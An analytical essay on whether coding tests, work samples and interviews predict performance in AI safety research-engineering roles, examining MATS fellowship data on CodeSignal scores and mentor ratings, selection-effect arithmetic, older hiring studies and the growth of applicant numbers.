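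In *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, a commentary on the revision, Hough and Oswald argue that validity depends on whether a test measures the same qualities that the employer later judges. In one of their examples, tests of how people would handle interpersonal situations predicted performance in medical schools focused on patient care but not in schools focused on basic science. They also report a meta-analysis that fits their view less well. It found that matching narrow abilities, such as verbal or numerical skill, to the tasks of the job made little difference. They suggest that the performance ratings in the studies it combined were too broad to show the benefit.

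Hough and Oswald also separate the method of a test from its content. An interview can cover almost any skill, including technical skill. The padding exercise with fixed hints is both a structured interview and a work sample. An employer therefore can't use the gap between 0.42 and 0.33 to decide between a technical exercise and an interview. A structured interview about past teamwork and a structured debugging exercise can both be classed as structured interviews, but could easily have quite different validities for research engineers.

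Machine-learning tasks clearly resemble research engineering more closely in content than algorithm puzzles do. The truth probe and the faulty training script both require the candidate to doubt a plausible number, which Two Sum never does. The essay *Interviewing is a noisy prediction problem*, by someone who has conducted about 2,000 interviews, objects that it doesn't matter that nobody turns binary trees upside down at work if the people who can do it also turn out to be good engineers.

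This is correct but incomplete, because there still has to be some reason to expect the correlation. The essay's reason is that algorithm puzzles can stand in for an intelligence test, which older research ranked first. That support has weakened considerably. A meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century, cited by Sackett and colleagues, puts the validity of cognitive ability tests at only 0.23. A puzzle that measures ability imperfectly should predict performance somewhat less well, unless it also measures something else relevant, such as fluency in programming. According to the essay, online coding tests have been a fairly good predictor in practice, despite focusing too much on algorithms.

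The case for puzzles and plain coding tests is stronger when the employer plans to train the people it hires. Work samples suit applicants who already have the job's skills, but Anthropic accepts fellows without machine-learning experience. Cognitive ability has long been a very strong predictor of how well people learn in education and training, though Sackett and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody had yet rechecked the figures behind this finding for the same correction error. A general test could therefore be the better choice for a fellowship, even if a realistic task is better for hiring experienced engineers.

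### How much a few hours can show

Programming skill itself seems to be measurable with short tasks. Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå (2014), in *Construction and Validation of an Instrument for Measuring Programming Skill*, had 65 professional developers from eight countries solve 19 Java tasks over two days. They scored the results with the Rasch model, which places people and tasks on one scale. In its simplest form, the chance that a person with skill *s* solves a task of difficulty *d* is

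1 / (1 + e^−(*s* − *d*)).

Someone whose skill equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding at it, and someone one unit above has a 73% chance. An employer can compare candidates who did different tasks if other people's results have established how hard each task is. The test was internally consistent, and its scores correlated with outside measures as theory predicted. This is good evidence that it measures programming skill, but weaker evidence that its scores would predict job performance.

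In a later study, *Relations between effort estimates, skill indicators, and measured programming skill*, Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl gave a shorter version of the test, with five tasks, to 104 developers at two companies in Poland and Ukraine. Years of experience, self-ratings and the companies' grades of junior, intermediate and senior correlated only moderately with the scores. Juniors did about as well as seniors on most of the tasks, although seniors cost about 44% more per hour. On the hardest task, which involved fixing a bug and extending a laboratory ordering system, 4% of juniors and 20% of seniors succeeded.

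The results could mean that companies judge skill poorly, which would be an argument for testing. They could also mean that companies pay senior developers for things the test leaves out, such as dealing with clients or interpreting vague requests. Knowing whether the scores correlated with the developers' later performance would help decide between these explanations, but the study didn't track it.

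Jørgensen and Grov (2021), in *A field experiment on trialsourcing and the effect of contract types*, invited 57 freelance developers with good reviews to do a two-hour work sample. Thirty-six completed it acceptably, and 16 of these went on to do a paid project. Among the 16, scores on the work sample largely failed to predict performance on the project. Jørgensen and Grov think the work sample may still have kept out people who lacked the necessary skills.

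This is the most direct test of a short programming work sample here, and the result is discouraging, but the experiment was far too small to be conclusive. If the true correlation among people like these were 0.33, a study of 16 people would have less than a 25% chance of producing a statistically significant result. An 80% chance would require about 70 people, or about 300 if range restriction had reduced the correlation to 0.16.

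In *Gains from improved recruitment of software developers*, Jørgensen argues that employers should concentrate on avoiding unproductive developers when filling a temporary role, and focus more on finding very productive ones when hiring permanently. A test that only identifies weak candidates may therefore be enough for a short contract. Safety labs mostly want very productive developers, so they need a test that also distinguishes good candidates from excellent ones.

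Longer trials might reveal differences that reviews and credentials miss. In *Better Selection of Software Providers Through Trialsourcing*, Jørgensen describes paying six freelance developers or small firms to build the same system. All six had excellent reviews and similar credentials, yet the work took them between 29 and 527 hours. The fastest provider also charged the least, made the fewest errors and wrote the most readable code. A cautious client would probably have rejected its bid as suspiciously low.

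Jørgensen recommends trials of at least one to two weeks, with a specification that deliberately leaves some things unclear. Companies that test programmers had told him that small, precise tasks identify people who can't program but may miss people who misunderstand complicated requirements or don't ask when something is unclear. On one online marketplace, none of the 176 projects that began with a paid trial failed, compared with 14% of projects without one. But clients chose whether to hold a trial, and careful clients may have fewer failures anyway. Such trials also attracted about two bidders instead of the usual ten, which could mean that weak developers stayed away or that good ones did.

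A longer trial also comes closer to showing how people work from day to day. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, which people reach when they are making their best effort, from typical performance over a long period. They describe a US Army project that measured maximum performance by having soldiers repair a broken radio while an observer ticked off the steps. A two-hour test can show whether a candidate knows how to check for leakage, but not whether they usually will. Someone who checks on the probe task because they know it will be marked may skip the check in the third month of a project, when nobody is looking.

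Small tasks also leave out much of what experienced people are good at. Feitelson (2015), in *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research*, warns that toy problems don't show how experts approach complex situations, and cites an estimate that professional programmers spend only about half their time coding. But some signs of expertise appear quickly. In one eye-tracking study that Feitelson reviews, some programmers, who averaged about six years of experience, read the code, formed a hypothesis and then ran a visualisation once or a few times to check it. Others, who averaged a year and a half, ran the visualisation to find out what the code did. An interviewer watching a candidate debug could notice the same difference within minutes.

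### Google's findings

Many popular claims about software interviews come from Google. *Google's brainteasers (that don't work) and Johns Hopkins Biostatistics Data Analysis* (Leek, 2013) lists the findings that the company's head of people operations had just made public: interview scores didn't correlate with success, brainteasers and test scores were worthless, and behavioural interviews worked best.

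Google kept the data private, so outsiders can't check how it measured success or corrected for selection. The comparison could only include people Google had hired, and it hired very selectively. If a company took the top 1% on interview scores alone, a true validity of 0.42 would shrink to 0.14 among the people it hired. Google also considered other things, so a strong application could make up for a mediocre interview, and the correlation could fall to zero or below, as in the university example. The finding is a reason to doubt that interview scores can rank people who have already passed, but it provides little evidence about whether the interviews kept out people who would have done badly.

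Another claim is that winners of programming contests do worse at Google. It comes from a talk about a statistical model of employees' performance by Peter Norvig, then a research director there. Furrow (2017), in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, explains why the result showed little even at the time. Furrow, who once led the engineering of Google's own contest, says the company had given contests too much weight in hiring. For example, Furrow got an internship with a physics degree, no experience, a good contest result and one phone interview. People hired for their contest results could then look worse than colleagues who had needed other strengths to get in.

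The data were also crude. The model gave the winner of a major international contest the same label as someone who had lost in a regional round. Many of its inputs overlapped, so the score for any one of them had no clear meaning by itself. Norvig has since withdrawn the claim, explaining that the correlation appeared in a small early data set and went away as Google collected more data. The claim is therefore no longer evidence against algorithm interviews.

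### Studies of coding puzzles

*A theory on individual characteristics of successful coding challenge solvers* looks for traits that go with high scores on algorithm puzzles. In the study, 32 software engineering students in Stuttgart solved three problems. Students with better grades in data structures and algorithms scored higher, with a correlation of 0.56 among the 18 who had a grade. Years of programming experience correlated with scores at 0.42. Whether students had contributed code to public projects made no clear difference.

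Conscientiousness, the tendency to be thorough and reliable, had a correlation of −0.35 with the score. If that held up, it would count strongly against using puzzles to assess researchers, who need to check their work carefully. But the researchers calculated 29 correlations, and five passed the usual threshold, when one or two would be expected to pass by chance. The scores were also coarse, with 11 of the 32 students tied at the same value. The study didn't measure job performance, so it can show what kind of student does well on puzzles but not whether employers should prefer that kind of student.

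The largest recent survey doesn't measure job performance either. In 2026 Romaniuk asked software engineers and managers to rate interviews in four periods going back to 2005, and analysed 911 complete responses. Four questions asked how far interviews had diverged from real work in areas such as problem difficulty and tool use. Each respondent's four answers for any given period were identical, which suggests a general impression rather than separate judgements. Respondents volunteered through Reddit and LinkedIn and didn't need to have experienced the periods they rated. Romaniuk acknowledges this and presents the results as the profession's memory of its interviews. The results may explain why engineers dislike the process, but an unpopular test can still predict performance.

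None of these studies gave the same people an algorithm interview and a role-specific task and then tracked their job performance. That may be because such a study would have to be large. Suppose the role-specific task has a validity of 0.33 and the algorithm interview 0.20. With a separate group for each test, researchers would need about 800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If everyone took both tests and the scores correlated at 0.5, about 400 people would be enough, provided the employer hired them without looking at either score.

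## Coding scores and later ratings in the MATS fellowship

MATS has coding scores and later mentor ratings for the same people, which makes its data the most direct evidence on whether a coding screen predicts research performance. In three cohorts, applicants with higher CodeSignal scores were more likely to get in, but among those who got in, higher scorers did not receive better ratings from their mentors. The analysis reporting these results recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight. The data support giving it less weight but don't show that it is useless.

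### Who produced the analysis

The overview, MATS (2026), is dated 10 May 2026 and introduces 31 separate analyses. It names no author, is hosted outside MATS's own website and doesn't say whether MATS endorses its conclusions. MATS staff or someone working for them probably wrote it, because the author had access to individual applications, test scores and mentor ratings.

An AI agent probably did much of the work for MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* The method notes mention "project memory" and CLAUDE.md, a file that gives Anthropic's coding agent its instructions. The "I" who lists the most trusted findings in the overview could be a person or a model, and it is unclear how much a person checked.

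Some of the text contradicts the tables beside it. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that applications explain under 25% of the variation, but its table lists 34% for one cohort and 26% for another. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* lists different sample sizes for the same calculation. The tables are more reliable because code presumably produced them, but code can also have errors. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, a bug silently emptied the columns for CodeSignal scores and mentors' choices, and preliminary checks caught it before the main analysis.

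### Scores, admission and ratings

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0, the three before summer 2026. All three cohorts took CodeSignal's staged 90-minute screen, so their scores are comparable.

The analysis measures the link between coding scores and admission with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant outscores a randomly chosen rejected one, counting a tie as half. Suppose two admitted applicants scored 560 and 500, and three rejected applicants scored 540, 450 and 400. The admitted applicant has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every admitted applicant outscored every rejected one.

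The analysis measures performance by mentors' ratings of fellows on a scale of roughly 1 to 10. Mentors rate domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, and the overall rating combines the four. The correlations compare the order of fellows' scores with the order of their ratings, so a few extreme values can't dominate the results.

| Cohort | Applicants with a score | Passed the mentors' bar | AUC for passing (95% interval) | Fellows with a score and a rating | Correlation with overall rating |
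|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78) | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 (0.63 to 0.76) | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.82) | 71 | +0.02 |

"Passed the mentors' bar" means an offer in cohort 9.0 and an approximation of acceptance in the other two.

The average of the three correlations, weighted toward larger cohorts, is about −0.09 (95% interval roughly −0.23 to +0.06). A strong positive correlation among fellows is therefore very unlikely, while zero is quite plausible. These figures exclude 77 of the 275 fellows whom mentors rated, because those 77 had no CodeSignal score.

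The link between scores and admission is weak evidence that the test measures anything useful. Reviewers in these cohorts probably saw the scores, so part of the AUC may reflect reviewers relying on them. Mentors who remembered a fellow's high score might also have rated that fellow more generously. That would have raised the correlation between scores and ratings, so the lack of a correlation is more striking.

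The rating for research execution comes closest to experimental productivity, and it has no clear relationship with the test either:

| Rating | 7.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain skill | −0.06 | −0.12 | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Research execution | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| AI safety knowledge | −0.18 | −0.33 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| Mission alignment | −0.29 | −0.33 | −0.14 | −0.25 |

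The last column uses the same weights as before. For research execution, the interval runs from about −0.21 to +0.08.

The correlation between coding scores and mission alignment is negative in every cohort, although the MATS analysis calls these correlations small and inconsistent. The combined interval is about −0.38 to −0.11, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Perhaps good programmers generally care less about AI safety. Or MATS may have admitted some people for their coding despite a weaker commitment to safety, and others for their commitment despite weaker coding. Such selection would also affect the correlation between coding and performance.

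### How a useful test can look useless

Suppose a fellowship scores applicants on a coding test and their research record. Among all applicants, the two scores are unrelated and follow bell curves. The test correlates at 0.30 with later performance and the record at 0.50. The fellowship measures each score in standard deviations from the average, adds the two, and admits the top tenth of applicants, those with totals above 1.81.

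Two applicants are admitted with the same total score of 2. One is 2 standard deviations above average on the coding test and has an average record, while the other has an average test score and a record 2 standard deviations above average. Their expected performance is 0.30 times the test score plus 0.50 times the record, which gives 0.60 for the first and 1.00 for the second. The better coder is therefore likely to be the weaker fellow, even though a higher test score raises expected performance among applicants with equal records.

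The same trade-off affects everyone near the cutoff. Selecting the top tenth removes 83.1% of the variance of the total. The test correlates at 0.707 with the total, and performance correlates at (0.30 + 0.50) / √2, or 0.566. Among the admitted applicants, the covariance of test and performance is therefore

0.30 − 0.831 × 0.707 × 0.566 ≈ −0.03.

Their test scores have a standard deviation of 0.765 and their performance has one of 0.857. Dividing the covariance by both gives a correlation of about −0.05. This is close to what MATS observed, even though the test in the example has a real validity of 0.30. The correlation for the research record also falls, from 0.50 to 0.26.

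Dropping the test would still be a mistake, because fellows admitted on the sum perform 0.99 standard deviations above the average applicant, while fellows admitted on their record alone would perform 0.88 above.

Giving the test less weight would help, though. The best formula weights the test and the record 3 to 5, and raises average performance to 1.02. The test's correlation with performance among those admitted is then slightly positive, about 0.07. In a simple model like this one, a negative correlation among fellows means that the test had too much influence on admission, not that it should have none.

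### How far the example fits MATS

The example exaggerates the effect because its fellowship relies more on the test than MATS did. In the example, an admitted applicant outscores a rejected one about 87% of the time (an AUC of about 0.87), while MATS's AUCs were between 0.70 and 0.78.

Reducing the test's weight to a little under half that of the record lowers the AUC to 0.73, the average of the three cohorts. The expected correlation among fellows is then +0.12, which is above the upper end of the combined interval for MATS, about +0.06. Selection can therefore explain some of the missing correlation, but probably not all of it if the test had a validity of 0.30.

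Running the calculation backwards gives a rough estimate of the test's validity among all applicants. If the rest of the application correlates 0.50 with performance, MATS's observed correlation of −0.09 corresponds to a validity of about 0.10, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.24. If the rest correlates 0.30 with performance, the trade-off lowers the observed correlation less, and the estimate falls to 0.02, with an upper limit of 0.17.

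Allowing for noise in the ratings widens the range a little. With a reliability of 0.46, the value Sackett and colleagues used for ratings of managers, the more favourable upper limit rises from 0.24 to about 0.27. The 0.33 they report for the average work sample still looks too high for this test. This analysis assumes normal distributions and a test unrelated to the rest of the application, so the second decimal place is unreliable.

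In cohort 10.0, in summer 2026, how well an application score predicted selection depended on which applicants were counted. MATS used a composite score to decide who could apply to streams, which are groups of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. A language model graded each application for research skills (50% of the composite), technical execution (35%) and soft skills (15%). According to the MATS analysis, the composite's AUC for predicting who would be on a stream's final list was 0.82 among all applicants to the empirical track and 0.68 among those who reached the streams. The score cutoff had already removed most of the weak applicants from the second group.

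Two studies of other selective programmes found similar null results. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that none of the applicant metrics they examined predicted how students performed in MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors as researchers, even when they compared only the top and bottom fifths. *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores were not Predictive* reports that a student group found no evidence over two years that its interview rankings predicted how engaged its fellows became. The group then admitted everyone it interviewed, which allowed a much fairer test.

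MATS can't admit everyone, but it could hide coding scores from reviewers for a while, so that high scores no longer make up for weaknesses elsewhere. If the true correlation between coding scores and ratings were 0.20, MATS would need about 200 fellows, or roughly two cohorts, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

### What mentors' ratings measure

Mentors rate research execution separately, but that rating overlaps with the other three. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single overall factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings, depending on the cohort. If the ratings were unrelated, it would account for about 25%. The observed range implies an average correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 between pairs of ratings.

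Psychologists call it a halo effect when a rater's general impression of someone influences every rating. Some of the similarity between ratings may be real, since people who are good at one part of research may also be good at others. But a mentor who enjoys working with someone may rate their execution highly without having looked closely at their code.

In the MATS analysis, a second factor accounts for another 21% to 23% of the variation, and the CodeSignal correlations range from −0.03 for domain skill to −0.25 for mission alignment. These results don't quite support treating the prediction of one rating as essentially the same as the prediction of any other, as the analysis does.

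Ratings are also close together. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports averages between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, and half of the fellows in cohort 8.0 were rated between 6.56 and 7.75. If one mentor's 7 is another's 8, that difference alone could move a fellow from the bottom quarter to the top half. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so many mentors rate too few fellows for anyone to correct for how generously they rate.

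Reviewers also score the research plans that fellows write during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* finds that these scores correlate only weakly with mentors' ratings (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three cohorts) and hardly at all with later publications. The plan scores and the ratings may measure different skills, or one or both may be mostly noise. Either way, a coding test could hardly predict both well.

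Cheating adds a smaller distortion. The CodeSignal analysis gives anyone marked as a cheater a score of zero, but doesn't report the number of zeros. Zeros among rejected applicants raise the AUC. If one rejected applicant in twenty had a zero, removing those people would lower an AUC of 0.71 to about 0.69. A zero can matter more among fellows. If the highest-rated fellow in cohort 7.0 also had the highest test score, changing that score to zero would lower the correlation by about 0.1.

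### A fellowship and a job

Mentors may see little of the work that a coding screen tests. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, and messages in between. In an hour, a mentor can judge a fellow's results and ideas, but probably won't read much code. By contrast, an employer's senior engineers review changes to a shared codebase and have to deal with the problems that bad changes cause.

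Fellowship projects are also more open-ended than the screen. *Applying to MATS* discourages people who want "tightly scoped tasks with well-defined answers", a phrase that fits a staged coding test. Fellows have only 10 to 12 weeks for the main programme, so choosing a good project may matter more than writing code that is easy to extend. An engineer who spends three years on the same training system has more need for extensible code.

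Some streams resemble a job more than others. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, Anthropic's mentors pitch the projects and generally share infrastructure, and some project teams meet daily. Streams also differ in the skills they look for. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates which rated skills made streams more likely to choose an applicant in cohort 10.0. Interpretability streams put by far the most weight on mathematics. Streams on AI control, which study how to use a model safely even if it might work against its developers, put the most weight on software engineering, closely followed by soft skills.

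A coding test might therefore predict performance in control streams but not in interpretability streams. Analyzing the two groups of fellows together would hide this difference. The CodeSignal analysis doesn't separate them, and with about 70 fellows per cohort, the groups would be very small if it did.

### The five-hour take-home

Cohort 10.0 offers a comparison between the screen and a realistic task. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint stream gave applicants a five-hour research-engineering take-home, designed independently of MATS's rubric. For the 87 people who completed it, the MATS analysis finds these correlations with the take-home score:

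| Earlier score | Correlation with take-home | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CodeSignal | +0.15 | −0.08 to +0.36 |
| Software engineering, from the application | +0.15 | −0.07 to +0.36 |
| Machine-learning engineering, from the application | +0.05 | −0.15 to +0.25 |
| Composite | +0.05 | −0.17 to +0.26 |
| Mathematics, from the application | −0.17 | −0.37 to +0.05 |

CodeSignal, in a version made for MATS, predicted later ratings no worse than any other measure, but every interval includes zero. All 87 people had already passed several stages, so range restriction probably weakened these correlations. The take-home's low correlations could mean that it measures skills the screen misses, as its designers presumably hoped, or that its scores are mostly noise.

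The stream seems to have given the scores weight in its selection. The six people it made offers to averaged 31.8 points, compared with 22.2 for the 80 it rejected after the take-home.

Nobody has published a comparison of these take-home scores with later performance at MATS. Cohort 10.0 had just started when the analysis appeared, so it had no mentor ratings. Even now, the sample would be small. Other streams put about 23 of the 80 rejected takers on their final lists, so at most about 29 of the 87 takers could have become fellows. With 29 people, a true correlation of 0.33 would have only about a 40% chance of reaching statistical significance. The MATS data therefore give no reason to believe that this take-home predicts performance better or worse than CodeSignal does.

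### The research-taste test

Many streams in cohort 10.0 also used a test of research taste, meaning judgement about which research is worth doing. Applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives the share of each grade that streams put on their final lists:

| Grade | Applicants | On a final list | Average score |
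|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% | 64 |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% | 53 |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% | 46 |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% | 35 |
| Marked as cheating with AI | 24 | 12% | 64 |

The cheaters scored as well as the best honest applicants, but streams mostly passed them over.

The research-taste score had an AUC of 0.63, about the same as the composite's 0.62 among the same people. The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03, so they could complement each other. Adding the research-taste score to the composite raised the AUC by 0.045, with an interval from −0.005 to +0.095. In the MATS analysis, adding CodeSignal raised the AUC by only 0.011, with an interval from −0.020 to +0.039.

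These results are promising, but they only cover selection. CodeSignal scores also predicted selection in three cohorts, but they did not predict later ratings. Streams seem to have seen the research-taste results as well, so the test may have predicted their choices partly by influencing them.

MATS also advanced 14 people to the streams because they scored in the top tenth on CodeSignal, although their composites were too low. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, streams put five of them on a final list and none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced normally. MATS concludes that this route added clear value, but the comparison is uneven because the high CodeSignal scorers had an average composite of 2.55, compared with 0.06 for the other group. Of everyone who reached the empirical streams, 19% made a final list, and chance could easily explain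 the difference between that rate and the high scorers' 36%.

### How much the whole application explains

CodeSignal scores may have failed to predict ratings because nothing in an application does. To test this, the MATS analysis fitted a model to each cohort using the coding score, education and reviewers' assessments of applicants' backgrounds. The models for cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 also included reviewers' scores for research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation.

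The models explained 8% of the variation in ratings in cohort 7.0, 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0. These figures are too high, because any model with many inputs fits some noise in a small sample. The first model appears to have five inputs and the others nine. Nine meaningless inputs would explain about 14% of the variation among the 67 fellows in cohort 8.0, and 17% among the 55 in cohort 9.0. The usual correction lowers the three results to about 0%, 23% and 12%.

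Explaining 12% to 23% of the variation is still a fair amount. It is equivalent to a correlation of 0.34 to 0.48 between the model's predictions and the ratings, among people whom MATS had already selected. The estimates are rough, but applications do seem to contain useful information, and most of it may come from reviewers' judgements. In MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, reviewers' scores alone explained 18% of the variation among 59 fellows in cohort 9.0, before any correction. CodeSignal's contribution to the models was small or negative.

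Publications are another possible measure of success. The models in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* include CodeSignal and have AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for predicting whether a fellow later published. But the analysis doesn't report how much CodeSignal contributed, and it tested each model on the same people used to fit that model.

The MATS analysis suggests that an application process can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, since ranking the strongest applicants is "largely guesswork". A coding screen might well be useful for identifying people who are unlikely to succeed, but MATS's ratings can't show whether it is, because applicants rejected for low scores never worked with a mentor and so have no ratings.

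### What MATS did next

MATS kept a coding test for cohort 11.0, despite the advice to drop or de-emphasise CodeSignal. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* gives an application deadline of 7 June 2026, four weeks after the analysis appeared. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by an accepted applicant, describes two tests of about an hour and a half each. One was an "applied AI assessment", in which applicants wrote evaluations of language-model outputs with help from an AI assistant. The other tested research taste with a fictional AI scenario.

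The applicant scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, which seemed low compared with scores posted on Reddit, but still got an offer from OpenAI's safety team. They thought their essay was the main reason they got the interview. At least one stream was evidently willing to overlook a modest coding score, though one case doesn't show how much weight MATS generally gave the test.

For winter 2027, MATS told applicants to the empirical track to expect one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical implementation, with three to five hours for the coding assessment, two to three times as long as the old CodeSignal screen. The initial application also includes a 20-minute reasoning test with numerical, probabilistic and spatial questions. This resembles a cognitive ability test, which may suit a fellowship better than a job. The programme starts on 19 January 2027, so mentors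 have not yet worked with anyone selected this way.

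## How growth in roles and applicants changed the tests

In winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants, about one in seven. In summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied for 120 places, or about eighteen per place. Interviews and take-home tasks are hard to run at this scale because each one takes up an expert's time. When the field was smaller, an employer had time to design a test for a single person.

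### When engineers were scarce

In *PhD or programming?*, a podcast interview by Wiblin and Harris (2018), Catherine Olsson recalls the work trial OpenAI gave her in 2016. She was about to leave a PhD in computational neuroscience and wrote to one of the company's founders, whom she knew slightly from university. OpenAI asked her to spend her afternoons and evenings building an interface for one of its tools. The trial went well, and OpenAI hired her as a software engineer.

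Daniel Ziegler joined OpenAI's safety team in 2018 as its first research engineer. He spent six weeks preparing for the interviews, working through a list of about 50 papers on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good behaviour) and reproducing a handful of them. The interviews mostly tested whether he could write this kind of code quickly and get it to work, which was also his daily work once he had the job.

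His preparation taught him things he could use at work. He and a housemate wrote their own version of a standard algorithm, and it scored well below OpenAI's published code. The way the published code prepared the video-game images mattered more than the bugs they had fixed.

OpenAI's safety team then had about six people. Ziegler thought that if it hadn't hired him, it would have been one research engineer short for at least half a year. Rejecting a good candidate by mistake could therefore leave the team short-handed for months. The team had also just opened a post for a software engineer with no machine-learning experience. Olsson (2018) described other safety teams that wanted more engineers in *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*.

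Three years later, in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021), Anthropic engineer Andy Jones called the shortage of engineers the main limit on the company's safety work. Jones traced the demand to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Safety researchers could now experiment on a fairly capable system, but the experiments needed custom software, sometimes millions of lines long.

Jones suggested that readers apply if they could write a substantial pull request (a proposed change to shared code) for a major machine-learning library. In a notice to a mailing list for women in machine learning, *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic* (2021), Jones wrote that all of Anthropic's research was essentially this kind of work. Anthropic spent nothing on this self-test, and it was hard to fake because a library's maintainers review each change before they accept it.

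The labs couldn't find enough experienced engineers, but the comments under Jones's post show that beginners already faced heavy competition. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit in Berkeley, had received 500 applications for a machine-learning bootcamp. It raised the number of places from 20 to 30 and still turned away many people who seemed promising. About one in seventeen applicants could get a place, which made the bootcamp nearly as competitive as MATS in 2026. One commenter, a self-taught web programmer, had spent four frustrating years trying to enter the field.

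### Three approaches from 2022 and 2023

In May 2022, DeepMind's two alignment teams advertised for scientists and engineers and put applicants through the company's standard process. Applicants had a call with a recruiter, then a technical quiz and a coding interview, then interviews about research and culture. The quiz covered mathematics, statistics, machine learning and computer science, and many of its questions were factual or theoretical.

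With a standard process, a small team doesn't have to write its own tests or train its own interviewers. But the tests weren't designed for safety work, and one of the teams was willing to hire someone with a poor coding interview if their past work and other interviews showed excellent conceptual reasoning, since many of its projects were conceptual. That team also began requiring applicants to explain in writing why alignment interested them, because it received too many applications to interview people who didn't care about the subject, and optional cover letters hadn't reliably identified them.

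Redwood used outside tests to help fill about 40 places at its second bootcamp, in August 2022. Redwood Research's *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp* describes a form, online tests and then a conversation with one of the organisers. The tests came from Triplebyte, a company that assessed programmers for employers. Candidates were soon preparing for this screen too. In *Resources For the Redwood Research Triplebyte Test*, a web developer asks how to study for it. Redwood used Triplebyte again that autumn to select people for a research programme on how language models work internally.

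The bootcamp let Redwood observe people for much longer than any of these tests did. Participants pair programmed for about eight hours a day for three weeks. Redwood offered jobs to four of the 28 people in the first group, and three accepted. That is a high rate, given that about two-thirds of the group were students who couldn't start work immediately.

MATS began using CodeSignal in winter 2023–24 because testing programming skill took up too much of mentors' time. It could afford tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to read every application to decide who should take the test, which removed much of the benefit of an automatic screen. MATS planned to test more people in the next round, and by cohort 9.0, 924 applicants had a score.

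In that first trial, 40% of the people MATS accepted had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. If both figures refer to people who took the test, a perfect scorer was about 2.7 times as likely to get in as the average test-taker. But one mentor turned down an applicant with a perfect score and another with a nearly perfect one, and later wished that the applicants had more programming experience.

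### The field in 2025 and 2026

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. The total has grown by about 21% a year since 2010, with most of the increase after 2020. The 2025 total includes 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 31 at METR and 15 at OpenAI, whose safety team had six in 2018. These figures include scientists as well as engineers, so there are fewer research engineering posts.

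The count is rough because it relies on an AI research tool to find organisations and on their websites to estimate staff numbers. It lists Apart Research twice, with 10 people and then 40. A commenter who works on technical safety at a university points out that it also misses academics and others outside self-described safety organisations. Some staff at the listed organisations don't work on safety, but the commenter expects the omissions to outweigh this. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, March 2026) roughly estimates the number of safety staff at the AI companies and concludes that they might fit on one transatlantic flight, which also suggests hundreds of people rather than thousands.

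Training programmes have expanded faster than this. Ryan Kidd of MATS reported that the programme supported 100 fellows twice a year and planned to raise that to 120. It reached 120 in summer 2026, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, and added a third annual cohort that autumn.

| Programme | Applicants | Places | Applicants per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood bootcamp, January 2022 | 500 | 30 | 17 |
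| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 7 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | about 2,200 | 120 | 18 |

Growth of 21% on a base of 600 would add about 130 posts a year, fewer than the number of fellows MATS now trains. Kidd says that 80% of fellows from before 2025 work on AI safety, but those cohorts were smaller. Unless the count of 600 misses many jobs, more of the later fellows will compete with each other for posts, and employers will see many applicants with similar CVs.

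### What a screen saves and whom it loses

Interviewing 2,200 applicants for an hour each takes 2,200 staff hours. If a cheap screen passes only 600 of them, the interviewers save 1,600 hours. That is nearly ten months of one person's work, or about $250,000 at the lower salary in Anthropic's alignment posting. But the employer loses any good candidates whom the screen wrongly rejects.

The number of good candidates lost depends on how well the screen predicts ability. Suppose that screen scores and ability both follow bell curves, and that the programme wants the 120 ablest applicants:

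| Correlation between screen and ability | Of the best 120, pass | Of the best 120, rejected | Interview hours saved per good candidate lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 33 | 87 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 60 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 81 | 39 | 41 |
| 0.7 | 103 | 17 | 94 |

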